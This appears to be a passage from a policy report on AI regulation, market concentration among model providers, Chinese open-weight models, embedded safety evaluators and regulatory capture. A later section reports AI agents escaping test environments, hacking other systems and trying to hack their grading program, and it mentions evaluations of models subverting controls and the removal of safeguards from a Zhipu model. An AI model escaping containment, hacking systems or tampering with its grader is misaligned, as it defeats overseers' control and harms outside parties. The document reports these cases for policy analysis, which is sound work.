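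EU lawmakers anticipated this. The current legal text, on the European Commission's page *Article 51*, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". Until the Commission amends it, a small developer whose model exceeds the threshold can ask the Commission to accept that the model is not among the most advanced.

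Raising the threshold risks exempting capable models, because better methods let developers build them with less computing. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters in use and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, or a third of the EU's threshold. Yet a month later DeepSeek used V3 to build R1, which competed with OpenAI's best public models.

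Revenue thresholds do not have this problem, but they can miss rich companies that sell very little. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product. If such a company trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, it would have only the lighter duties in California and New York. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed threshold, based on spending on AI research or computing, would cover it.

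### Duties that customers pass on

A large customer can demand the same paperwork by contract even from a supplier that the law exempts. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool, for example, has its own duties and may want test results, documents and a promise of compensation from the supplier. The supplier then bears much of the cost whatever its size, so size thresholds probably help small suppliers less than the legal texts suggest.

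The AI Act relies on contracts of this kind. A company that sells a high-risk system must agree in writing with its suppliers on what information, technical access and other help they will provide. This requirement can protect a small firm against a powerful model provider, and since the Omnibus, authorities can fine a supplier that does not comply. But it can also burden a small supplier whose component ends up in a large company's product. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

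Larger companies can use their terms of sale to avoid some duties. When a firm turns another company's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original company normally has to hand over documents and explain known flaws, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. In that case, the firm that adapted the system has to meet the requirements with much less help or look for a supplier that permits such uses.

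Developers of open-weight models often don't have to write documentation for downstream firms. This saves the developers money but may leave more work for a small firm that uses the model in a high-risk product. The firm can test the model directly because it has the weights, but a commercial provider with complete documentation may still look cheaper.

### Companies just above a threshold

A safety team costing 25 million dollars would take 5 per cent of revenue at a frontier developer with revenue of 500 million dollars, but 0.5 per cent at one with 5 billion. The burden shrinks faster with company size than it did under the French labour rules, because the cost of those rules kept growing with the workforce.

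In the EU, the equivalent burden is small. A company that outgrows the small mid-cap category at a revenue of 150 million euros can no longer use simplified documentation and faces a higher maximum fine. But even a new quality management system would cost it less than 0.3 per cent of revenue in the first year. The companies that stand to lose the most are much smaller ones whose ownership disqualifies them from the simplified system.

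Frontier developers are also unlikely to limit their growth to avoid SB 53. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and a company growing that fast would go from $500 million a year, the law's revenue threshold, to several billion within months. A developer with slower sales growth would spend longer just above the threshold, where compliance costs are highest relative to revenue, and would still have to pay for ever larger training runs to keep up.

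## Whether small firms come to depend on a few model providers

A law can concentrate the AI market by leading small firms to buy from the same few model providers, even if none of those firms close. The EU's high-risk duties are the most likely to have this effect, but they don't apply until December 2027. Figures from 2026 on which providers small firms use therefore mostly reflect price, quality and habit, and are a baseline for measuring the law's later effect.

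### Market shares in 2026

*AI agents* (2026), an opinion from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84 per cent of the market for AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with some independence). PPC Land, a marketing news site, traces the figure to worldwide data for May 2026 from the research firm Sensor Tower. Tech Digest gives Sensor Tower's shares for AI assistants that month as 46.4 per cent for ChatGPT, 27.7 for Google's Gemini and 10.3 for Anthropic's Claude. These total 84.4 per cent, so the French figure almost certainly describes people who use assistants, not companies that buy models to build products on.

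Ramp, an American company that manages business expenses, records which AI providers its customers pay. In April 2026, 34.4 per cent of them paid Anthropic and 32.3 per cent paid OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). The Decoder points out that Ramp counts how many companies pay each provider, not how much they spend, and that most of its customers are American.

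The most detailed spending data come from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to more than 400 models through one connection. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) analyses its paid requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In the final week, open-weight models accounted for 48.4 per cent of tokens but only 15.3 per cent of spending. A token from a proprietary model therefore cost, on average, about five times as much as one from an open-weight model.

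Model developers' market shares were much more concentrated when measured in dollars than in tokens. The HHI was 3,436 by dollars, equivalent to about three equal firms, and 1,117 by tokens, equivalent to nine. Since January 2024, the dollar index had risen by 72 per cent, while the token index had fallen by 26 per cent.

That rise could reflect a change in OpenRouter's customers more than a change in the market. At the start of 2024, those customers used open-weight models for 84 per cent of their tokens, which was surely not typical of businesses. OpenRouter also handles only about 2 per cent of the world's tokens, and Borri and colleagues warn that its users are probably more technically skilled than most.

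| Source | What it counts | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorité de la concurrence | Probably people using AI assistants | Three companies have 84% | Models that firms build products on |
| Axios, from Ramp's data | Mostly US businesses paying each provider | Anthropic 34.4%, OpenAI 32.3% | Amounts spent, free models |
| Borri and colleagues, dollars | Spending through OpenRouter | HHI of 3,436 | Direct purchases, models that firms run themselves |
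| Borri and colleagues, tokens | Text processed through OpenRouter | HHI of 1,117 | The same |

The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. The number of developers with the best model at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and a model usually kept such a position for only a few months. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic and warns that a few companies control chips, cloud computing and data.

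### How many models a firm relies on

A firm that pays two providers can still depend on one. On OpenRouter, 70 per cent of accounts have used at least two providers, and the average account has used more than five models. But only 35.8 per cent of applications used two or more models in the latest month, slightly fewer than in January 2025. The median application sent all its tokens to one model.

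*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern among firms. More of them were using several models, but most still concentrated their use on one, which suggests that they were trying out alternatives rather than spreading their risk. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, reports in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16 per cent of businesses pay both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the share of a year earlier. Ramp's data don't show why these businesses use both. Engineers may prefer one and the sales team the other, or companies may be testing a second supplier before choosing between them.

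A firm that uses only one model may still be able to switch to another. Customers of OpenRouter, for example, can often do so by changing the model's name in a line of code. CCIA's *New Economic Report Finds Dynamic Competition Across the GenAI Stack in APAC* cites how quickly Chinese developers moved to domestic models after losing access to OpenAI's. CCIA is a trade association whose members include Google and Amazon, so it has an interest in showing that customers can leave easily. But the developers did switch, and under worse conditions than an ordinary change of supplier.

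Switching gets harder as a firm builds around a model. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* lists workflows, prompt collections, fine-tuning procedures and other software as things a customer may have to redo. The French authority adds that an agent is harder to replace once it has stored a history of its users. In OpenRouter's data, 80 per cent of the top ten developers by spending kept their place in the top ten over 12 weeks, but only 35 per cent of the top ten models did. These figures are consistent with some customers staying with a developer while changing models, perhaps to upgrade to its next release.

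Subsidies for small firms would not necessarily make them less dependent. Xu and colleagues find that a subsidy for using models can lead an established developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy and to disclose less about its model. A firm that builds on the model then pays more, even with the subsidy, and finds the model harder to adapt.

### Price, quality and speed

Most firms have good reasons to rent a model that are unrelated to regulation. A firm that rents needs no servers or specialists to run them, and it can start the same day. Renting has also become much cheaper. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price its customers paid for a million tokens then fell from 1.15 dollars in March to 0.68 in the summer, after OpenAI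 and Anthropic had cut prices. But agents use far more tokens for each task, so a firm's bill may still rise.

Price alone would favour open-weight models. In the 2026 journal version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that these models cost about 90 per cent less than comparable proprietary ones. A firm doesn't have to run them itself, because many hosting companies offer the same open-weight model and compete on price.

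Many buyers pay for proprietary models anyway, and quality is the most obvious reason. Suppose a legal software start-up sends 100,000 queries a month. A proprietary model costs 5 cents a query and an open-weight one half a cent, so the open-weight model saves 4,500 dollars a month. But if 2 per cent more of its answers need a correction that takes 3 dollars of staff time, the corrections cost 6,000 dollars, which is more than the saving. For sorting emails, where an error costs almost nothing, the open-weight model is the better choice.

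*State of AI* (2026), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, concludes that buyers will pay extra for models they trust. It finds that a 10 per cent lower price is associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. But this estimate comes from comparing different models, and the expensive ones are usually better, so it doesn't show how customers would react if one model's price changed. Demirer and Fradkin's team estimated that use of open-weight models rises by slightly more than 10 per cent when the price falls by 10 per cent. Borri and colleagues found no clear effect of price on use when they compared the same model on the same day at different hosts. A tenfold price difference may affect customers' choices less than its size suggests, but these estimates vary too much to show how much less.

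### How a legal duty could change the choice

OpenRouter and Ramp record what customers buy but not why, so their data can't show whether anybody chose a provider for legal reasons. The case that regulation will push small firms towards large providers therefore depends on how the duties work and on evidence from related markets.

A firm that must document its own product needs information about the model inside it. A large provider with a legal department can prepare this documentation once for all its customers, while a firm that downloads free weights may have to test the model and write the documentation itself. The auditability standard in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* is a documentation requirement of this kind, but the paper models only one vendor, so it cannot show which kind of vendor would lose sales.

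Ready-made compliance documents matter most to firms that use little AI, because the documents' value does not grow with the number of queries, while the saving from a cheaper model does. The 2021 study for the European Commission put the cost of five high-risk requirements at 29,277 euros. Suppose that a proprietary provider's documents would save a start-up half of that, and that an open-weight model would cut its yearly model bill by 90 per cent. In the first year, the proprietary model would be the better buy if its bill were below about 16,000 euros, and the open-weight model would be the better buy above that. A fixed compliance cost could therefore push the smallest customers towards proprietary providers while leaving larger ones free to choose among providers. Proprietary providers would lose this advantage if a hosting company sold the same documents with an open-weight model.

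Large providers can also offer indemnities, which are promises to pay if a customer gets into legal trouble. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims. Models with free weights usually come without an indemnity. But a copyright indemnity does not cover fines for breaking the AI Act, so it would be a poor reason to choose a provider for a high-risk product.

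Firms could avoid modifying a model for fear of becoming legally responsible for it. This is unlikely for ordinary fine-tuning in the EU, where only modifications above a high threshold carry that responsibility. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published variants of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, by August 2026. The AI Act's duties on foundation models had begun a year earlier, so the rules have not stopped people from adapting models. However, the count is worldwide, probably includes many hobby projects, and does not capture European start-ups that decided against fine-tuning out of caution.

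Some firms may avoid open-weight models because they worry that the developer trained a model on copyrighted books or copied a rival's outputs in breach of its terms. American agencies have accused several Chinese developers of copying rivals' outputs. Proprietary providers would gain if firms avoided all open-weight models, but European or American open-weight models could gain if firms avoided only the suspect ones.

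Customers can also insist that a small firm use an approved supplier. A bank may allow only models that its security team has already reviewed, and reviewing a tenth model takes about as much work as reviewing the first. GDPR is a partial precedent, since websites mostly kept Google when they cut back on suppliers, although they may have done so for its quality. For AI, the approved supplier could be a cloud company that offers models from many developers. The firm would still have many models to choose from, but it would depend on the cloud company instead. The French authority recommends that the European Commission consider whether such marketplaces should come under the Digital Markets Act.

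### American companies that use Chinese models

The best evidence against growing dependence on a few American providers is a joint investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, published on 20 November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. The committees' Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, collected documents and briefings from the home-rental company Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Both chairs were alarmed by what they found.

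Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has spent at least $5,000 each on computing and operating costs for 25 Chinese model families it deployed. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only when an independent developer recognised it.

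These companies gave ordinary commercial reasons, which Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises as low cost, easy customisation and good performance. Legal doubts about the models' origin did not deter these three companies. However, the chairs picked them because they were using Chinese models, so the chairs would not have picked a company that had rejected such models on legal advice.

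Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer, so their use of Chinese models would not appear as a payment to a Chinese provider in data such as Ramp's. This is a serious flaw in any measure of dependence based on payments to developers. If a company processes half its text with a free model on its own servers and pays OpenAI to process the rest, OpenAI receives all of the company's payments to developers but processes only half of its text.

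Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that, according to the investigation, Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models, and the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a recent independent comparison, behind six Chinese ones. Downloads are a rough guide to use, because an automated test may download the same file a thousand times, while a company that downloads it once can serve millions of customers.

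DoorDash said that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately. A company in that position is not very dependent on any one provider. It can also keep using the models it has already downloaded, even if the developer raises its prices or goes out of business.

A small firm that has downloaded a model has no guarantee of access to future versions. The chairs warn that Chinese developers are losing a lot of money on their low prices and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. American supply has been uncertain too. Meta let anybody download its Llama models until 2025, but offered Muse Spark, released in April 2026, only through its own apps and a paid connection. OpenAI moved partly towards openness by releasing open-weight models alongside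 its proprietary ones.

None of the three companies is small. Airbnb and DoorDash employ engineers who can test dozens of models and run the best of them, which a start-up with five employees can't easily do. The chairs say that start-ups are adopting Chinese models too, and hosting companies make this practical by running the models for them. But the detailed evidence comes from companies that would have had plenty of choice regardless, so it is strong evidence that large providers have real competition and weaker evidence of how many small firms take advantage of it.

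### A bar on Chinese models

The chairs want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow waiver. They also want to bar them from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. Congress has not adopted the proposal. If it did, some firms would lose their cheapest alternative to the large American providers, regardless of their compliance costs.

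The effect on small firms would depend on what counts as contract work. A start-up might have revenue of 1 million dollars a year, including 50,000 from a federal agency, and spend 10,000 dollars a year on a Chinese open-weight model. A comparable proprietary model would cost ten times as much. If the ban on Chinese models applied only to work for the agency, and that work made up 5 per cent of the start-up's use, the start-up would pay an extra 4,500 dollars a year and have the trouble of running two models. If contractors had to give up Chinese models altogether, it would pay an extra 90,000 dollars, which is more than it earns from the agency. It would do better to give up the contract, and a larger company with a proprietary model would probably get it. An American or European open-weight model would be a cheaper replacement, if one were good enough.

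The effects could reach many more firms indirectly. A contractor that must keep Chinese models out of its work has to check the software it buys, and Composer 2 shows how hard it can be to tell which models a product contains. The chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside each product. Tracing and certifying those models would be a largely fixed cost for a small software company. Some contractors might avoid the checking by accepting only products built on a few well-known models.

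The chairs cite Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telephone equipment, as an example of what happens when the government acts late. The American phone companies that bought the equipment were mostly small and rural, and they chose it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later set up a 5 billion dollar programme to replace it. That ban therefore also burdened mainly small firms, although public money covered some of the cost. The chairs conclude that the government should act early this time, before more companies come to rely on Chinese models.

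The chairs' security concerns deserve weight. Bot Mutiny describes independent research, cited in the investigation, in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. That is a good reason to keep them out of a power station's software. The chairs also found that someone could remove most of the safeguards from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu for about $4,400. This is worrying because criminals could use the model, but a rule for federal contractors would not bind them.

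The chairs also want the government to support American open-weight models, which could offset the loss of choice. The House Select Committee on China says in its *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) that it examined whether American policy keeps companies from having to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap Chinese ones. If Congress imposed the bar before good American alternatives existed, contractors would have only the expensive or proprietary models. The order in which Congress adopted the two proposals would therefore matter a great deal to small firms.

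### A study that could identify the effect

A researcher could test whether the AI Act makes small firms more dependent on a few model providers by following start-ups in the EU and the United States from well before December 2027 until a year or two afterwards. The main outcome would be the share of each start-up's AI work done by models from the three largest providers. Counting work instead of payments would include free models that firms run themselves. The researcher should also record how many providers each firm uses and how long it would take to replace the main one.

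Comparing the two regions would not be enough. A developer might release a new model later in Europe, or European start-ups might simply prefer different products. The AI Act also applies to American firms that sell in the EU, so the American group should include only firms without European customers. A better design would compare start-ups with high-risk products, such as software for grading students, with start-ups whose products are not high-risk, such as games:

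effect = (EU high-risk change − EU low-risk change) − (US high-risk change − US low-risk change)

Suppose the three largest providers' share rises by 15 percentage points among European makers of grading software and by 8 points among European game developers. In the United States, it rises by 9 points among makers of grading software and by 7 among game developers. The estimated effect of the law is (15 − 8) − (9 − 7), or 5 points. Comparing only the grading companies in the two places would give 6 points. Hiring software would be a worse choice than grading software because New York City and Illinois already regulate its use, so the American group would not be free of regulation.

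Detecting a 5-point effect would take a large sample, because many start-ups use a single model and any switch can move their share from 0 to 100 per cent or back. If the changes have a standard deviation of 40 points, the estimate's standard error with *n* firms in each of the four groups is 80/√*n*. The study would then need about 2,000 firms in each group, or 8,000 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point effect at the usual significance level. Detecting a 10-point effect would take a quarter as many.

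The study could also help distinguish the possible legal reasons. If firms wanted documents, they should move to whichever providers supply them, including hosts of open-weight models. If they were afraid of modifying models, fine-tuning should decline even among firms that stay with the same provider. If customers were pressing them, the change should appear mainly among start-ups that sell to banks, hospitals and governments. A game developer would have little reason to change in any of these cases.

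OpenRouter's records include the country each request came from, so they could provide an early indication. But the accounts are anonymous, so a researcher could not easily tell a grading company from a game developer. Ramp knows who its customers are, but few are European. Cloud companies can see how much computing a firm buys, though not necessarily which model it runs. The researcher would probably have to survey the start-ups and ask some of them to share their bills. The researcher should also add new start-ups to the sample every few months, since a firm founded after the law took effect may choose a large provider from the beginning and never switch.

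The EU's postponement of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 offers another way to test whether the law is causing start-ups to change providers. Start-ups that expected the earlier date may already have begun to change. If the law was their reason, the changes should have slowed after the postponement and should pick up again as December 2027 approaches. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if start-ups were changing providers because of better or cheaper models.

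An American rule barring federal contractors from using Chinese models would be easier to study. Public records show which companies have federal contracts, so a researcher could compare contractors with similar firms that sell only to private customers. The effect would also be immediate and visible, because contractors using the barred models would have to replace them. The researcher could then count how many switched to another open-weight model and how many to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

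## Oversight and lobbying when few developers are regulated

If small firms come to rely on a few model providers, governments will have fewer companies to watch. But each of those companies will have more influence over its regulators and the rules they enforce.

### What a regulator gains from a short list

Skilled supervisors are scarce. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access to its work similar to its own staff's. Placing six evaluators at each of ten frontier developers would take 60 people. If 1,000 developers had the same capability, equal coverage would take 6,000 qualified people, who might be impossible to find. At $500,000 per evaluator per year, the annual cost would rise from $30 million to $3 billion.

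A large developer can also afford to wait. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Anthropic has pushed back its releases and delayed training its next model for six weeks. A startup with enough money to last a year would spend more than a tenth of it in that time.

A provider's safeguard covers every product that uses its model. If 10,000 products use the same model, a better filter against requests for help with biological weapons covers all of them. The filter does nothing about open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards. For regulators to have this advantage, dangerous capabilities would therefore have to be concentrated as well as spending, but open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed models.

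Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can raise standards across the industry. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in that practice. He writes that this works best for a leader, although being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The approach also requires rivals who want the same recruits, which is an argument for having several careful developers rather than one.

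### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "employee-like access". The evaluators would report incidents, examine both the training process and the finished models, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

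In October, Anthropic described its arrangements with outside evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access than METR and have less freedom to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such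 as deception.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised more than this in September, when he matched Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but also concludes that the pilot does not meet the pledge. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo says OpenAI narrowed Apollo's access, which could leave the team unable to tell whether the models would act against users.

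Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This is important because a report that mentions no problems could mean that the evaluators found none or that they could not look for any.

Evaluators also have few places to work when there are few developers. METR has staff in both companies, so if it quarreled with either, it would lose much of its access to frontier AI. An evaluator with 20 possible hosts could be blunter. Both arrangements are voluntary, so either company can decline to renew.

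### How supervisors come to depend on developers

Bank supervision, which Amodei cites as a precedent, gives some reason for concern. David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009 and found its staff too deferential to the banks they oversaw. One person he interviewed reported seeing supervisors captured by the banks within three weeks on the job. The supervisors had legal powers that METR and Apollo lack, but they still relied on the banks' cooperation to get information quickly and tended to avoid confrontation.

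AI supervisors will also have to recruit from a small pool. dossier.today's *The Federal AI Moat*, an opinion piece hostile to Anthropic, argues that nearly everyone qualified to audit a frontier model works for a company the audits would cover, or for an institution those companies fund. This is exaggerated, since METR and Apollo exist, but demand for qualified auditors is about to grow. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and that California will designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. An auditor who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to be lenient. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should help a little.

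Penalties become harder to use against a company that many others rely on, as prosecutors found with the four large audit firms. The American government restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June 2026 but lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rules. A government that deals with two or three companies can settle matters quickly by telephone, but outsiders cannot tell what either side conceded.

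Close supervision of model providers can also miss harm that arises when other firms use their models. A model might pass every test for help with weapons and still rank job applicants unfairly once a firm has built it into hiring software. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026) argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing those of frontier models, and that developers should not have to do it alone. But many of the firms that use AI are small, and the fixed costs of compliance burden small firms most. A government that wants to spare them will be tempted to regulate only the providers, even where the harm arises from how the models are used.

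### The Commission's reported investigations

The European Commission may soon show whether a regulator will confront the largest developers. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In the case that most alarmed Amodei, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He writes that Anthropic had similar but less severe incidents.

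According to the reports, neither company's size nor its wide use has kept it off the Commission's list so far. The short list made a first inquiry easy. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

The Commission seems to have depended on the companies' own disclosures, though. If a disclosure leads to an investigation, the developer may disclose less next time. The AI Act partly counters this by requiring developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, so staying silent is also risky. But the requirement only deters silence if someone else might discover the incident, which is a good reason to have evaluators on site.

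The law's reach is also uncertain. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research covers tests that a company runs before it releases a model. If they are right, the Commission could have no case even after a clear incident in which both companies are willing to cooperate. An investigation also may not lead to a penalty, and nobody will know whether the Commission is prepared to fine or restrict a provider that European firms rely on until it has to decide.

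### Stigler's theory of capture

"Regulatory capture" has several meanings. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) uses the term for a company that cannot repeal a law and so takes control of the officials who enforce it. Its main example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline).

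The economist George Stigler used the same example in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), but he argued more broadly that an industry usually seeks regulation and that governments design it mainly for the industry's benefit. The state can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hinder substitute products or fix prices. Politicians provide these favours in exchange for votes and campaign funds.

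Companies can outlobby the public because the public's losses are spread across many people. Suppose a rule is worth 250 million dollars a year to each of four companies and costs 100 million households 12 dollars a year each. The companies gain 1 billion dollars in total and households lose 1.2 billion, so the rule does more harm than good. But each company can pay for a large lobbying campaign, while a household would spend more than 12 dollars' worth of time just learning about the rule.

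Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because lorries were taking their short-distance freight, and farmers wanted high ones. Limits did tend to be higher in states where farms had more lorries, and where railways mostly carried long-distance freight, for which lorries competed less.

Applied to AI, Stigler's theory predicts that the largest developers will favour rules that keep out newcomers, and will usually win. This fits some parts of the industry better than others. The losers from a rule against new frontier developers would include Meta, chip makers and venture capital firms, which have billions of dollars at stake and, unlike the scattered households in Stigler's theory, can lobby as well as anyone. Small downstream firms are more like those households, although investors often campaign in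 their name.

Capture can also weaken rules. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) catalogued how AI companies influence regulation, and found that they most often did so by shaping the public debate and by evading or contesting existing laws. Companies and governments most often argued that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Companies will use these arguments whether they want no rules at all or fear rules shaped by their competitors.

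### Two California bills

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, was the first major test of where developers stood on regulation. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and a yearly independent audit, and the state could have sued them over serious harm.

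The largest developers could have supported the bill as an entry barrier, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. Anthropic asked for amendments that limited the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and after getting some of them wrote that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs. Elon Musk, who owns a frontier developer, supported the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it on behalf of startups, although hardly any startup could spend 100 million dollars on one training run. The firm argued more convincingly that the bill could hurt startups indirectly, because small firms that built on Meta's open-weight models would suffer if liability made Meta stop releasing them.

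The bill protected small firms by applying only to the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it might therefore have missed dangerous smaller ones.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, dropped the compulsory audits, the shutdown requirement and the new liability. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed, and several trade associations opposed it. OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European commitments instead. Meta called the bill a positive step after it became law.

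Stigler's theory fits this lobbying poorly if it means that large firms want costly rules. Most of them resisted the expensive bill and opposed the cheap one less strongly, as companies that simply dislike costs would. A looser version, in which each company lobbies for whatever suits its own business, fits all of their positions. Meta released open-weight models and feared liability for what others did with them, while Anthropic sold access to closed models and had already published a safety framework. But this version would fit any outcome, so it cannot help anyone decide whether a particular bill is a case of capture.

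### The dispute of 2026

OpenAI proposed its own federal framework on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that this was the day after a White House executive order on AI and the same week that Altman met congressional leaders.

In his September essay, Amodei also called for AI progress to slow down. Besides the embedded evaluators, he wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and he wanted governments to seek coordination with China. Altman agreed within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction. On 29 September the developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

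On 30 November Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds better AI, and pacing of the frontier. VandeHei and Allen report that a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and Hassabis endorsed a call for a global pact. These statements overlap with Amodei's plan, but none endorses its details. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

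David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture". "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, adding that the plan would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" in business. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner quotes his earlier statement that Anthropic was running a capture strategy "based on fearmongering". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported in September that Sacks had suggested an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which had drawn attention to AI reform, was "orchestrated".

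Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, objects more to developers' influence over policy than to costs. In remarks quoted in Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*, he said that what OpenAI and Anthropic are pushing is "very dangerous" because it could lead to "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy". Lonsdale is an investor in Anthropic and says he is proud of it. His objection is more credible because he would gain if the rules protected Anthropic from competition, though he has other investments that might lose.

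In *AI is hardly the first industry where the big guys demanded regulation*, the columnist Timothy Carney (2026) mocked the belief that big business "always wants to be left alone". A week later, in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, he argued that the companies don't need to capture anything, since big business already "has custody, as the father of the regulations". His argument is close to Stigler's original claim that industries seek regulation.

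Some critics of Amodei want more regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doesn't think the industry should police itself.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". At least at the frontier, this suspicion deserves more attention than the argument about fixed costs. Competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly can all save money at their customers' expense, which is why competition law is wary of such agreements. An article in Lawfare proposes a narrower solution for joint safety research, in which the authorities would promise to weigh its benefits and harms case by case instead of treating it as automatically illegal.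 That would let developers share test results without letting them agree on how fast to progress. If developers do not write the law, a legal limit on the pace of development is also safer for competition than one they negotiate among themselves.

### Campaign money

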